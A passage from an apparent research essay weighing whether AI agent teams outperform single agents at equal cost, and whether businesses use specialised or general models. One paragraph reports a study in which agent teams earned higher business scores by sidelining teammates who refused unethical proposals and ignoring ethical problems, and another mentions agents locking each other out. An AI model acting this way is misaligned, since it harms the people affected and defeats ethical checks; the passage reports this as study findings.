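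One agent with all the clues was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used. Where someone can put the evidence together, dividing it among agents puts the team at a disadvantage that the tester created.

### Fifty web apps

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested newer models on building software, which gives a team much more to divide than multiple-choice questions do. In October, Vals AI had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications, alone and as teams. In a team, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Other agents then tested each finished app by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed.

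| Model and effort | Alone: score, cost per app | Team: score, cost per app | Gain in points | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22 | 84.9%, $3.07 | +7.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT 6 Sol, max | 89.0%, $4.82 | 90.4%, $8.54 | +1.4 | 1.8 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08 | 91.2%, $9.10 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 89.8%, $23.77 | 93.2%, $122 | +3.4 | 5.1 |

Only the 7.3-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it remains significant after allowing for the four comparisons. However, Vals AI ran each setup only once, and 50 apps are too few to rule out moderate gains in the other three comparisons. For Opus at maximum effort, the data are consistent with anything from a 1.4-point loss to an 8.3-point gain.

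The team cost 2.5 times as much, so its significant gain does not show an advantage at equal budget. For the same $3.07 per app, a user could run a single Sol agent at maximum effort on 51 per cent of the apps, chosen at random, and at medium effort on the others. The expected score would be 83.5 per cent, only 1.4 points below the team's. Running a single Opus agent at medium effort on 65 per cent of the apps, and a single Sol agent at medium effort on the rest, would cost the same and score about 86.6 per cent, 1.7 points above the team.

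The trade-off is worse for the most expensive team, which scored 1.7 points more than a single Opus agent at medium effort but cost 30 times as much.

Most of the extra money went on rereading, because each subagent keeps its own working notes and copy of the specification and sends them to the model again with every call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per app, compared with 55 million for a single agent.

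Better design can reduce this overhead. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) presents a system that needed about 50,000 tokens per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while other multi-agent systems needed 105,000 to 170,000 on tasks that both solved. The system saves tokens largely by behaving like a single agent unless the task needs more than one.

### Teams that score higher on business goals

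Some comparisons find much larger gains for teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave teams and single agents ten consulting problems and two software projects. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored 0.55 higher on business value in the consulting problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also scored 0.48 lower on ethics, measured by how well proposals followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

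The business score reflects willingness to act unethically as well as ability. The researchers chose problems in which unethical solutions tend to be more profitable, such as increasing a bank's profits from loans. A single agent sometimes refused to write the proposal or changed the subject, which earned it a low business score. When some agents in a team refused, the others stopped emailing them and finished the job. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, also tended to ignore ethical problems that a single agent would have considered. Some of the teams' advantage therefore came from ignoring ethical constraints, which a single agent might also do if instructed to.

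The comparison didn't match tokens or money either, although the single agent did get extra iterations on the software projects. The result also depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, the teams' lead on business value fell to 0.06 in consulting and 0.01 in a hospital treatment task, but stayed at about 0.10 in a news recommendation task. With GPT-5-mini, single agents were much more effective than teams, because the model couldn't reliably send emails in the right format.

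### How much time a team can save

Time is a budget too, along with tokens and money. If a job has to be done by tomorrow, a single agent may be unable to spend as much money as a team would by then.

The limit on what parallel work can save is Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and s agents share it, the job finishes faster by a factor of

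S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a job would take one agent ten hours, and nine of those hours of work can be divided among several agents. Five agents need one hour for the part that can't be divided and 9/5 = 1.8 hours for the rest, so they finish in 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. A hundred agents need 1.09 hours, and no number of agents can finish in less than one hour. If only five of the ten hours can be divided, five agents finish 1.7 times as fast as one, and even an unlimited number would only halve the time.

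Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this limit holds for teams of agents in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, which appeared as a preprint in March and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. In the preprint's experiments, teams of one to five copies of a model wrote programs that consisted of 20 subtasks, and the researchers varied how many of the subtasks depended on each other. As the law predicts, teams saved the most time when the subtasks were independent and almost none when they formed a long chain. Even on the most parallel tasks, the average speed-up was only 2.19, significantly below the limit.

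On the chained tasks, teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. Teams that had to divide the work themselves did worse than teams with assigned subtasks. They overwrote each other's files and started subtasks before the earlier ones they needed were ready. Their median speed-up was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work that a slow one had left waiting.

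On the web apps, the Sol team at maximum effort cut the median time from 38.4 minutes to 27.6, a speed-up of 1.39. As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, five subagents would give that speed-up if about 35 per cent of the work ran in parallel. The Opus team took 174.1 minutes, compared with 74.7 for the single agent. Its lead agent planned how the parts of the app would fit together and then sent out builders and testers in successive waves, so many tasks had to wait for others to finish. The two teams had the same instructions and the same 50 apps, which suggests that the time saved or lost depends on how the lead agent divides the job as well as on the job itself.

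### Tasks that favour a team

Teams have the clearest advantage when a job divides into many parts, a program can check each part, and time matters more than money. In the second Fermat formalisation, which Martin describes, 1,000 agents wrote about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 230 days to write as much, so the team was roughly 190 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, 1,000 agents can be that much faster only if at least 99.5 per cent of the work can run in parallel. Few jobs come close to this. The 190-fold estimate assumes that one agent would need as many tokens as the team, and Anthropic hasn't published a single-agent run that would test this.

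Teams may also do better on very long chains of steps. After their invented ledger example, Anchan and Sen ran a real experiment, again with equal thinking budgets per step. They measured how a single agent's accuracy fell as its history grew, and how much each handover reduced accuracy. From these measurements alone, they predicted that a relay of agents, each handling five transactions, would overtake a single agent at about ten transactions. In tests with 20, 50 and 100 transactions, the relay won every time, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They didn't test ledgers shorter than ten transactions, where they predicted the single agent would win.

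In an extreme case, Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a single error by giving each step to fresh agents and taking a vote. An agent that got each step right 99.999 per cent of the time would solve it without an error about once in 22,000 attempts.

But a relay is hardly a team, since its members are copies of one model that work one at a time. A single agent could get much the same benefit by replacing its history with a short summary every few steps, so single agents may well absorb the relay's advantage. Tran and Kiela's results support this. When they replaced 70 per cent of the text with random words, a sequence of agents beat the single agent, but when they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead. Teams helped when the model could no longer use its context well, a weakness that better training might fix.

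Tools can also make a team look better than it is. Anchan and Sen mention an expert-designed division of labour that raised GPT-5's score on one task from 57.0 to 96.5 per cent, a far larger gain in accuracy than teams made in any of the other tests. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists this result as a case where the team and the single agent had different tools, so a single agent with the team's tools might have scored just as well.

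A task that requires private evidence would be harder for one agent to take over. If two hospitals can't share patient records, their agents may be able to exchange conclusions that neither could reach alone, and a single outside agent couldn't replace them by thinking longer. This case fits the collective path better than a faster team of copies does, because the agents know different things and answer to different operators. It is also the least tested case, since the experiments on web apps, exam questions and ledgers all had one operator who could give any agent all the evidence.

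## Does teamwork help less as models improve?

The change in teams' advantage from one model to the next is better evidence of the path than the size of that advantage today. Suppose teams beat single agents by five points at equal budget. That lead is consistent with either path, because a team can help for a while before a single model can do the same work alone. But if general AI is arriving as one model, each new release should need less help, and the lead should shrink towards zero. If it is arriving as a network, better models should also be better team-mates, so the lead should last or grow. Nearly all the teams in the relevant tests are copies of one model, so even a growing lead would mainly raise the probability that a team of copies reaches general AI first.

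### The 45 per cent ceiling

The main evidence for a shrinking advantage comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the paper that reported the 45 per cent ceiling. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, three agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without checking them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work. In the decentralised design, three agents debate. The hybrid design is the centralised one with direct messages between agents. The researchers tested 260 configurations of these five designs, using up to nine models and six benchmarks. They kept prompts and tools the same, and each system averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

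| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Relative change, best design | Relative change, worst design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
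| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8 per cent on Finance-Agent is a rise of 28.2 points.

The two extreme results reflect how well each task divides among agents. A single agent made a diorite wall in Minecraft in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. Financial questions divide much better. One agent could read the news while others went through company filings and assessed operations, whereas a single agent did one search after another and covered too little.

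To find out when teams help, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a system's score from such things as the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score on the same benchmark. Two of its terms produce the ceiling. If the single agent's score is P, measured in standard deviations from the average, the effect of adding agents is roughly

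0.040 − 0.236P

The predicted benefit of adding agents falls to zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a score of about 45 per cent. Above that, the formula predicts that more agents will lower the score.

The formula explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373) on configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler formula that uses just the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent. The full formula correctly predicted the best design for 87 per cent of the left-out configurations, but when the researchers tried three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three.

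The ceiling may also depend partly on the choice of benchmarks. Adding agents made almost no difference on average, so the point where it stopped helping and started hurting had to fall near the average single-agent score of 46.6 per cent. Harder or easier benchmarks might have moved that point.

### How a ceiling can appear by accident

Some of the decline is arithmetic, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. Suppose a team always rescues one in five of the tasks that a single agent fails. It gains 12 points when the agent scores 40 per cent but only 2 points when the agent scores 90, though the team is equally useful. Researchers can reduce this problem by using log odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The choice of scale can reverse a result. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reread Kim and colleagues' figures for SWE-bench Verified, centralised teams were 1.7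 points behind on average but slightly ahead in log odds, mostly because GPT-5 nano's score had risen from 5 to 35 per cent. The 100 per cent limit can only shrink a gain, so it can't explain why teams did much worse than single agents in Minecraft.

A more serious objection is that the effect of the single agent's score is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of task. Single agents scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench and Finance-Agent, yet the best team gained 0.6 points on the first and 28.2 on the second. Single agents did best on WorkBench, and a team still beat them there. With only six benchmarks, a few hard tasks that happen to be easy to divide can make it look as if teams help more on hard tasks in general.

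Kim and colleagues checked for this by treating the data as six groups instead of 260 independent results. The term behind the ceiling was then no longer statistically significant, as its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor, but this mainly means that systems score higher where a single agent does too. Designs that let errors spread still did worse where the single agent was strong, which gives the ceiling some support. In the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

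Random error can also create a decline from nothing. A team's gain is its score minus the single agent's score, so a single agent that got lucky will appear both more capable and less in need of help. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, work out the size of this error. If β is the true slope of the gain against ability, and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that is real, the slope that a researcher measures tends towards

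λβ − (1 − λ)

With 20 tasks, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, λ is about 0.64. A researcher would then measure a slope of −0.36 even if β were zero, so a model that scored 10 points higher than another would seem to gain 3.6 points less from teamwork.

Kim and colleagues' regression predicts scores, not gains, so it largely avoids this error. Their check on the ceiling is more vulnerable to it. The 45 per cent rule correctly predicted whether the best team would win in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark, each with 20 tasks. When Yang and Shi simulated a similar check, at least 15 correct predictions occurred in 4 per cent of simulations with a real decline and 1 per cent of those without one. Such a result is therefore about four times as likely if there is a real decline, which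 makes it useful evidence, but far weaker than 15 out of 16 might seem.

### A test with simulated customers

In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the ceiling in customer service. Their agents had to help airline, retail or telecom customers, played by another model, while following the company's written policy. They compared a single agent with a team of three copies of the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. The team's token limit was four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's token use per conversation.

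Thirteen pairings of a model with a type of customer passed the basic checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in the other, and on average it scored 30.5 points lower. The single agent was ahead at every level of capability in the fitted results, though the estimates for the weakest models are very uncertain. The rule predicted that the team would win the two pairings where the single agent clearly scored below 45 per cent, but the team lost them by 13 and 22 points. The rule was right about the ten clearly above 45 per cent. Always predicting a win for the single agent would have been right about all 12.

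The type of task probably explains part of this. Customers reveal what they want a little at a time, so an orchestrator can't divide the job in advance as it can with a financial report. The team was also seriously handicapped because its orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database agent's tools. When the orchestrator ordered a change to a record, the database agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised that to 72 per cent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the full experiment.

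They did test a single agent that planned and reviewed each step, with the same token limit as the team and full access to the tool descriptions. It beat the team by 24 and 8 points in the two pairings below 45 per cent. The team therefore lost mainly because it split the work, or because the split hid the tools from the planner, rather than because of the planning itself.

This experiment is evidence against a universal 45 per cent rule, but it provides little evidence about the trend. To avoid the false slope, Yang and Shi judged each model's ability by its scores with the other two types of customer. They estimated that a team gained 0.41 points less for each extra point of ability, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.51 points less to 0.68 points more. That range is consistent with teams falling rapidly behind as models improve or slowly catching up.

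### Newer models cooperate better

A fixed ceiling makes sense only if models cooperate about as well as they used to. Kim and colleagues' main results come from models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and their follow-up with newer models hints at a change. On BrowseComp-Plus, the original models gained almost nothing from the centralised design and 2.9 points from the decentralised one. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gained an average of 8.3 points from the centralised design and 7.7 from the decentralised one, even though they also scored higher alone. Three models on one benchmark are too few to establish a trend, but if teamwork helped less as models improved, the newer models should have gained less than the original ones.

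Anthropic published more direct evidence in August 2026. In one experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the main version. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of theirs, but mainly because the agents worked separately, with a typical agent writing nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the experiment, merged most of its work while also sharing files.

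Every team built a bad game, whichever model it used. Newer models got in each other's way less in the experiment, but we can't tell whether their teams have a larger advantage over a single agent, because Anthropic didn't report what one agent could have built with the same budget.

Newer models were better at settling conflicts too. Anthropic assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others.

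Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks are more informative because they include a single agent for comparison. When the facts were spread among four agents, groups of most models scored more than 60 points lower than one agent that had all the facts, but Mythos 5 groups scored only about 15 points lower. Even perfect teamwork could only match the single agent on this task, so the result shows that groups are losing less from having the facts divided, but it can't show whether a group could outperform one agent.

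Anthropic also had 45 agents search open-source software for security flaws while sharing what they learned. They found far more flaws in total than agents working separately, but they used more tokens and looked at more of the code. In the parts of the code that both methods covered, they found a similar number of flaws per token. The two methods found mostly different flaws, so a user might want both.

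Other researchers are less optimistic about cooperation. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when working in pairs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where they lost nothing by helping and were instructed to help, and found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Anthropic itself warns that coordination doesn't follow naturally from intelligence.

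Copies are also weaker team-mates because they think alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Cooperating better won't give such a team the complementary skills that a patchwork needs. There is also little sign yet that mixing models would raise the best performance a team can reach. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed debating teams scored 2.0 points higher.

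Which design works better can also depend on the model. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, had models write programs along with computer-checked proofs that the programs were correct. One design ran 16 agents separately and counted a problem as solved if any of them succeeded. The other split each proof into smaller goals for a team. Gemini 3 Pro solved 57.7 per cent of the problems as a team and 55.6 per cent with separate agents, but separate agents did better with the other three leading models:

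| Model | Separate agents | Team | Team's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | +2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | −11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | −6.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | −7.4 |

Teamwork helped only the model that did worst alone, which is consistent with a ceiling. But the other models did worse in a team, and their loss didn't grow with ability. The team was also allowed twice as many turns in total as a model working alone.

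### Less need for help, more skill at giving it

Better models need less help, but they may also waste less effort and mislead each other less often. A simple formula that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives for debates shows how these effects combine. Let p be the share of agents that have the right answer, a the chance that a round of discussion corrects an agent that was wrong, and b the chance that it misleads one that was right. The round changes p by

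(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b).

With invented values of a = 0.18 and b = 0.22, discussion stops helping once a model is right 45 per cent of the time. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time gains 2 points from a round, while one that is right 70 per cent of the time loses 10. If the better model is also harder to mislead, so that b falls to 0.06, the threshold rises to 75 per cent and the model gains 1.2 points. It has half as many wrong answers to correct as the weaker model, but discussion still helps slightly because the team's members mislead each other less often.

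So a ceiling measured on 2025 models could be too low for 2026 models. Cooperation also can't keep increasing a team's advantage on the same tasks forever. Even if discussion never misled anyone, the gain would be (1 − p)a, which disappears as p approaches 100 per cent. On a benchmark that stays the same for several years, the advantage will therefore eventually shrink, even if teams are becoming more useful on harder problems.

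### A fair test of the trend

To decide between the two trends, a tester would measure the team advantage at equal budget over several generations of models, on tasks that stay equally hard for the newest single agent. For each generation, the tester would pick new tasks, with the same mix of subjects, that the model solves alone about 40 per cent of the time, so that the room for improvement stays the same. The tester would then compare a single agent, a team of copies and a team of different models, all with the same information and tools. The tester would use one set of runs to choose the tasks and another to compare the systems, to avoid mistaking luck for ability.

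Such a test needs a lot of tasks. The difference between two scores near 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 30 points with 20 tasks per system, and about 3 points with 2,000. Existing comparisons are far too small. The Vals AI test of web apps, for example, covered 50 apps and two models from the same year.

If the advantage of teams of copies and of mixed teams fell towards zero over several generations of models, that would be good evidence that general AI is arriving as one model. If the advantage grew equally for both, it would favour copies. Only a growing lead of mixed teams over copies would point to a network of agents with complementary skills. Kim and colleagues have published their code and results for each task, so a tester could start by running the same five designs with current models on harder tasks.

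## Do deployments rely on specialised models or general ones?

Most companies that use AI rely on general-purpose models, often several at once. Some also train specialised models, which can beat the leading general ones at narrow tasks, usually by a few points and at a much lower cost. Specialised models matter to whether general AI arrives as a network of agents, because such a network needs members with different skills.

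### The economic argument for specialists

Tomašev and colleagues expect developers to build these specialists because frontier models, the most capable available, are far too expensive for most tasks. They argue that the extra quality rarely justifies the price, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Developers meet that demand with many specialised agents, and routers send each task to a suitable one. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialists might still cost slightly less. The network would grow faster if agents were easy to install and replace. However, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of companies that had replaced a model in a live system needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering.

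This argument explains why businesses want cheap models, but a cheap model doesn't have to be specialised. One small general model may be good enough for both sorting emails and summarising contracts.

A company also has to recover the cost of training a specialist. If training costs F and the specialist saves s on each task, the company breaks even after F/s tasks. Fireworks AI, which sells model training, ran 100 legal tasks on Claude Opus 4.7 for $954 and on a tuned version of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with public weights, for $84, a saving of $8.70 per task. Kimi would probably have cost about the same to run without the tuning, so most of the saving comes from choosing a cheaper model, and the tuning is worth paying for only if it improves the answers. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters spent roughly $40 million over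 two years on its own legal model, although the final training run cost less than $450,000. Even if the full $8.70 came from tuning, a $40 million project would break even only after about 4.6 million tasks.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 position paper by NVIDIA researchers, makes the related argument that small models are capable enough for many of the narrow, repetitive steps on which agents spend much of their time, and that they are cheaper and easier to adapt. *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* cites the paper alongside Amazon research in which a model with 350 million weights beat one with 175 billion on some tests of tool use.

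Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, has since worked with a partner to train a model with 27 billion weights to search a simulated law firm's past cases. The model did about as well as leading frontier models and cost 90 per cent less per query. It earned 190.8 points per 100,000 tokens, compared with 129.3 for the most efficient frontier model and 37.2 for the same small model without the training. NVIDIA's argument therefore held up on this task, but mainly because of the training, and the specialist saved money without outperforming the frontier models.

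### General models keep catching up

Specialised models have often quickly lost their lead to general ones. In March 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights trained on both financial documents and general text. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 came out the same month and did better than BloombergGPT on several financial tests. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got GPT-4 to score 90.2 per cent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained for medicine, had scored 86.5. The researchers did not change GPT-4's weights, but put similar solved questions in the prompt and took a vote among several answers.

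Law followed a similar course. In May 2025, Harvey reported that seven models, when used within its software, had outscored the first system it had tested on its legal benchmark less than a year earlier. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) gives scores on the same benchmark for general models without that software. These rose from 60 per cent for the GPT-4o generation to 90 per cent for the GPT-5 generation.

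In a Financial Times column (published in Arabic by Al Bayan as *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, 2026), John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor say that developers who claimed a specialised model had matched the frontier often meant an older generation of frontier models. In one example, Harvey and Fireworks AI improved Kimi K2.6 by almost 40 per cent on legal tasks and matched the leading models at an eleventh of the cost. But a few days before they published, Anthropic had released a new Opus model, which retook the lead.

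When a newer general model overtakes a company's specialised one, the company can repeat its training on a newer base model. C3 AI, which sells business software, has done this through five generations, according to Lorica. Thomson Reuters started from Qwen and the coding company Cursor from Kimi K2.5, both general models with public weights. Specialised models therefore improve when general models do, and the fact that a new general model beats an old specialised one doesn't show that specialised training has stopped working. A fairer test would compare the newest general model with a specialised model built on the newest available base.

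### What surveys of model use measure

A company that says it uses many models or agents could be doing different things. It may buy several general models and use each where it works best. It may give one model several roles, such as researcher and reviewer, by changing the prompt. Or it may use models trained for particular domains. Only specialised training is strong evidence for the collective path, and only if the specialised models can do something that general models can't. The other two arrangements are not strong evidence because general models have largely overlapping skills, whatever their prompts.

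In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 large companies for a16z, an investor in OpenAI. Of these, 81 per cent were testing or using at least three families of models, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. But large companies had moved away from fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples) and towards better prompts and routing. Startups often did use fine-tuned models.

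Companies buy several models mainly because each is better at different things, according to an earlier survey by a16z (2025). Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI led in chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic in software development and data analysis. This is weak evidence for the collective path because, although the models complement each other to some extent, a company that uses one for chat and another for code hasn't combined them into a more capable system.

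Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses records from the software of more than a thousand customers rather than managers' answers. More than 70 per cent of the organisations used three or more models. Datadog says one reason is that companies match models to tasks, but it also found that they are slow to retire old models. GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026, although OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. Developers' standing instructions made up 69 per cent of the text that models read, as we would expect if companies adapt general models mainly through prompts.

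Some companies make models work together. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) reports that the technology company F5 found that organisations use an average of seven models and that 52 per cent chain or orchestrate several. However, Datadog found that 59 per cent of requests to agent applications involved only one service call, and only 18 per cent involved three or more. Both findings can be true, since an organisation that chains models for one rare task still counts towards F5's 52 per cent. Neither company's figures show how many of the models are specialised.

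Counting products is even less informative. Okta reports that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform by June 2026, but two platforms can run on the same model.

### How concentrated usage is

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of the market shares:

HHI = Σs²

Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the effective number of models, meaning the number of equally popular models that would give the same index. If three models have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the effective number is about 2.6.

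OpenRouter publishes developers' shares of the text requests that pass through its service. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, the nine largest shares were 26.5, 20.1, 18.5, 10.7, 5.5, 4.7, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.8 per cent, with DeepSeek first. The index is about 0.16, or about 6.1 effective developers. All other developers together had 8.3 per cent, which is too little to change the index much.

Spending by large companies is more concentrated. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share at about 56 per cent in their January survey. That share adds 0.31 to the index, so the effective number of developers can't exceed 3.2, however the rest of the market is divided. OpenRouter's data probably overstate variety, because it attracts customers who want to switch between models.

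The result also depends on what counts as one model. The effective number for the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in late October is 6.6 if two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash count separately, but 4.3 if they count as one. With versions counted separately, the effective number for the top ten in mid-September is 7.6, using figures from OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026).

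All ten October models are general-purpose. Five have "Flash" in their names, a common label for fast, cheap models, and two were free. Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model, processed only about 7 per cent of the ten models' tokens. Tomašev and colleagues seem to be right that customers avoid paying for frontier models when they can, but on OpenRouter the cheaper choice is usually another general model. These figures would leave out most specialised models that companies run themselves.

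A low index also does not show that models are specialised. Suppose law, medicine, finance and coding each account for a quarter of all usage. If each field has its own specialised model, the four models have 25 per cent each, and the effective number is 4. It is also 4 if four interchangeable general models each do a quarter of the work in every field. Within each field, however, the index is 1 in the specialised market and 0.25 in the general one. A forecaster should therefore calculate the index for each field, then check whether the leading model there is a specialist or just a popular general model.

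### What companies gain from their own models

Several companies have compared a model trained for their field with leading general ones. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, gave its results to VentureBeat. The investment firm Bridgewater reported its results on sorting financial documents in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. The legal results are from the Fireworks AI test.

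| Task | Specialised model | Best general model tested | Specialist's running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving customers' issues | Fin Apex 1.0, 73.1% | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, 71.1% | Lower, according to Intercom |
| Filtering financial documents | Tuned Qwen3-235B, 84.7% | 78.2% | 13.8 times lower |
| Completing legal tasks | Tuned Kimi K2.6, 15% | Opus 4.7, 14% | 11.4 times lower |

The legal specialist completed one more task out of 100, which could easily be chance, so the only clear gain is in cost.

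Intercom's two-point gap amounts to about 40,000 conversations a week, because its agent handles over two million. Fin's announcement, *The age of vertical models is here*, calls Apex the best, fastest and cheapest model for customer service. Fin says that Apex 2.0 resolves 8.6 per cent more issues than Apex 1.0, which would put its resolution rate at about 79 per cent if the measure is the same. But GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 have also had several successors, so the current gap could be larger or smaller.

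Bridgewater's result is better evidence that training can add something a prompt can't. Frontier models were right about 50 per cent of the time with a simple prompt and about 75 per cent of the time with detailed instructions written by experts. Improving the prompts automatically didn't raise accuracy any further. Bridgewater then trained Qwen on its investors' judgements about which documents were worth reading, and the tuned model made about 30 per cent fewer errors than the best frontier model. The firm says experts can put only some of their judgement into a prompt, and a model can learn more of it from their decisions. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think this lead may last longer than most because other developers don't have the firm's private knowledge.

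The "right" answers in this test were the ones Bridgewater's investors had chosen, though. A new human analyst would also disagree with them at first and learn their preferences on the job. A general model that could learn the same way might not need a specialist's help.

Bridgewater (2026) later tested models on turning questions into database queries, where private taste matters less. A tuned Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, but it was trained on a corrected version of the same benchmark's data, so it may have partly learned the benchmark's phrasing.

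Harvey's Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 trained on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, came first on one of Harvey's benchmarks and second on another. Training almost doubled the share of tasks it completed on the second benchmark, an increase of 9 percentage points, and improved its results on legal benchmarks it hadn't seen in training. Some of Tenet's advantage may come from Harvey's scaffold. On one outside benchmark, the scaffold raised the score of Kimi K3 without this training from 58.8 to 67.5 per cent, while the scores Harvey used for rival models came from the benchmark's standard scaffold.

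Harvey has also trained separate models to review company acquisitions, extract data from documents and search a firm's records. Its main model can call them as tools or subagents. This is unusually close to a patchwork, because the models have different weights and complementary skills. But it covers only one profession, and Harvey was still moving the work from research into its products.

Even a successful specialised model may do only a small part of a product's work. Thomson Reuters' model handles about 5 to 10 per cent of the requests in CoCounsel, its legal assistant, mostly reviewing large collections of documents. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with some smaller ones, handle the rest.

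### Are specialists better or only cheaper?

A company may choose a specialist because it is cheap or can run on the company's own servers, which keeps documents private. A specialist chosen for these reasons may not be better than a general model at any task. To test whether it is, a tester could ignore cost and give the best general model the same documents, tools and labelled examples as the specialist, with as many tokens as it can use, then count the tasks that only the specialist solves.

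Average scores don't show whether a specialist model solves tasks that a general model can't. Two models that each solve 80 per cent of the tasks cover all of them together if they fail on different ones, but the specialist adds nothing if they fail on the same ones. Some differences will be due to chance, so the tester should also run the general model a second time and count how many new tasks it solves. The specialist adds ability only if it solves clearly more new tasks than that second run. Running the specialist's base model in the same scaffold, without the extra training, would show whether the training caused the improvement.

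Price changes are a rougher test. If a general model's price falls by a factor of ten, companies that chose specialised models to save money should start to switch, while those that need a specialised model's skills should keep it. Researchers could also survey companies on whether they would keep their specialised model if the best general one were free and ran on their own servers. If many said yes because the specialised model did better work, a forecaster would learn more from that than from the number of models they use.

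## How much of the market goes to orchestration?

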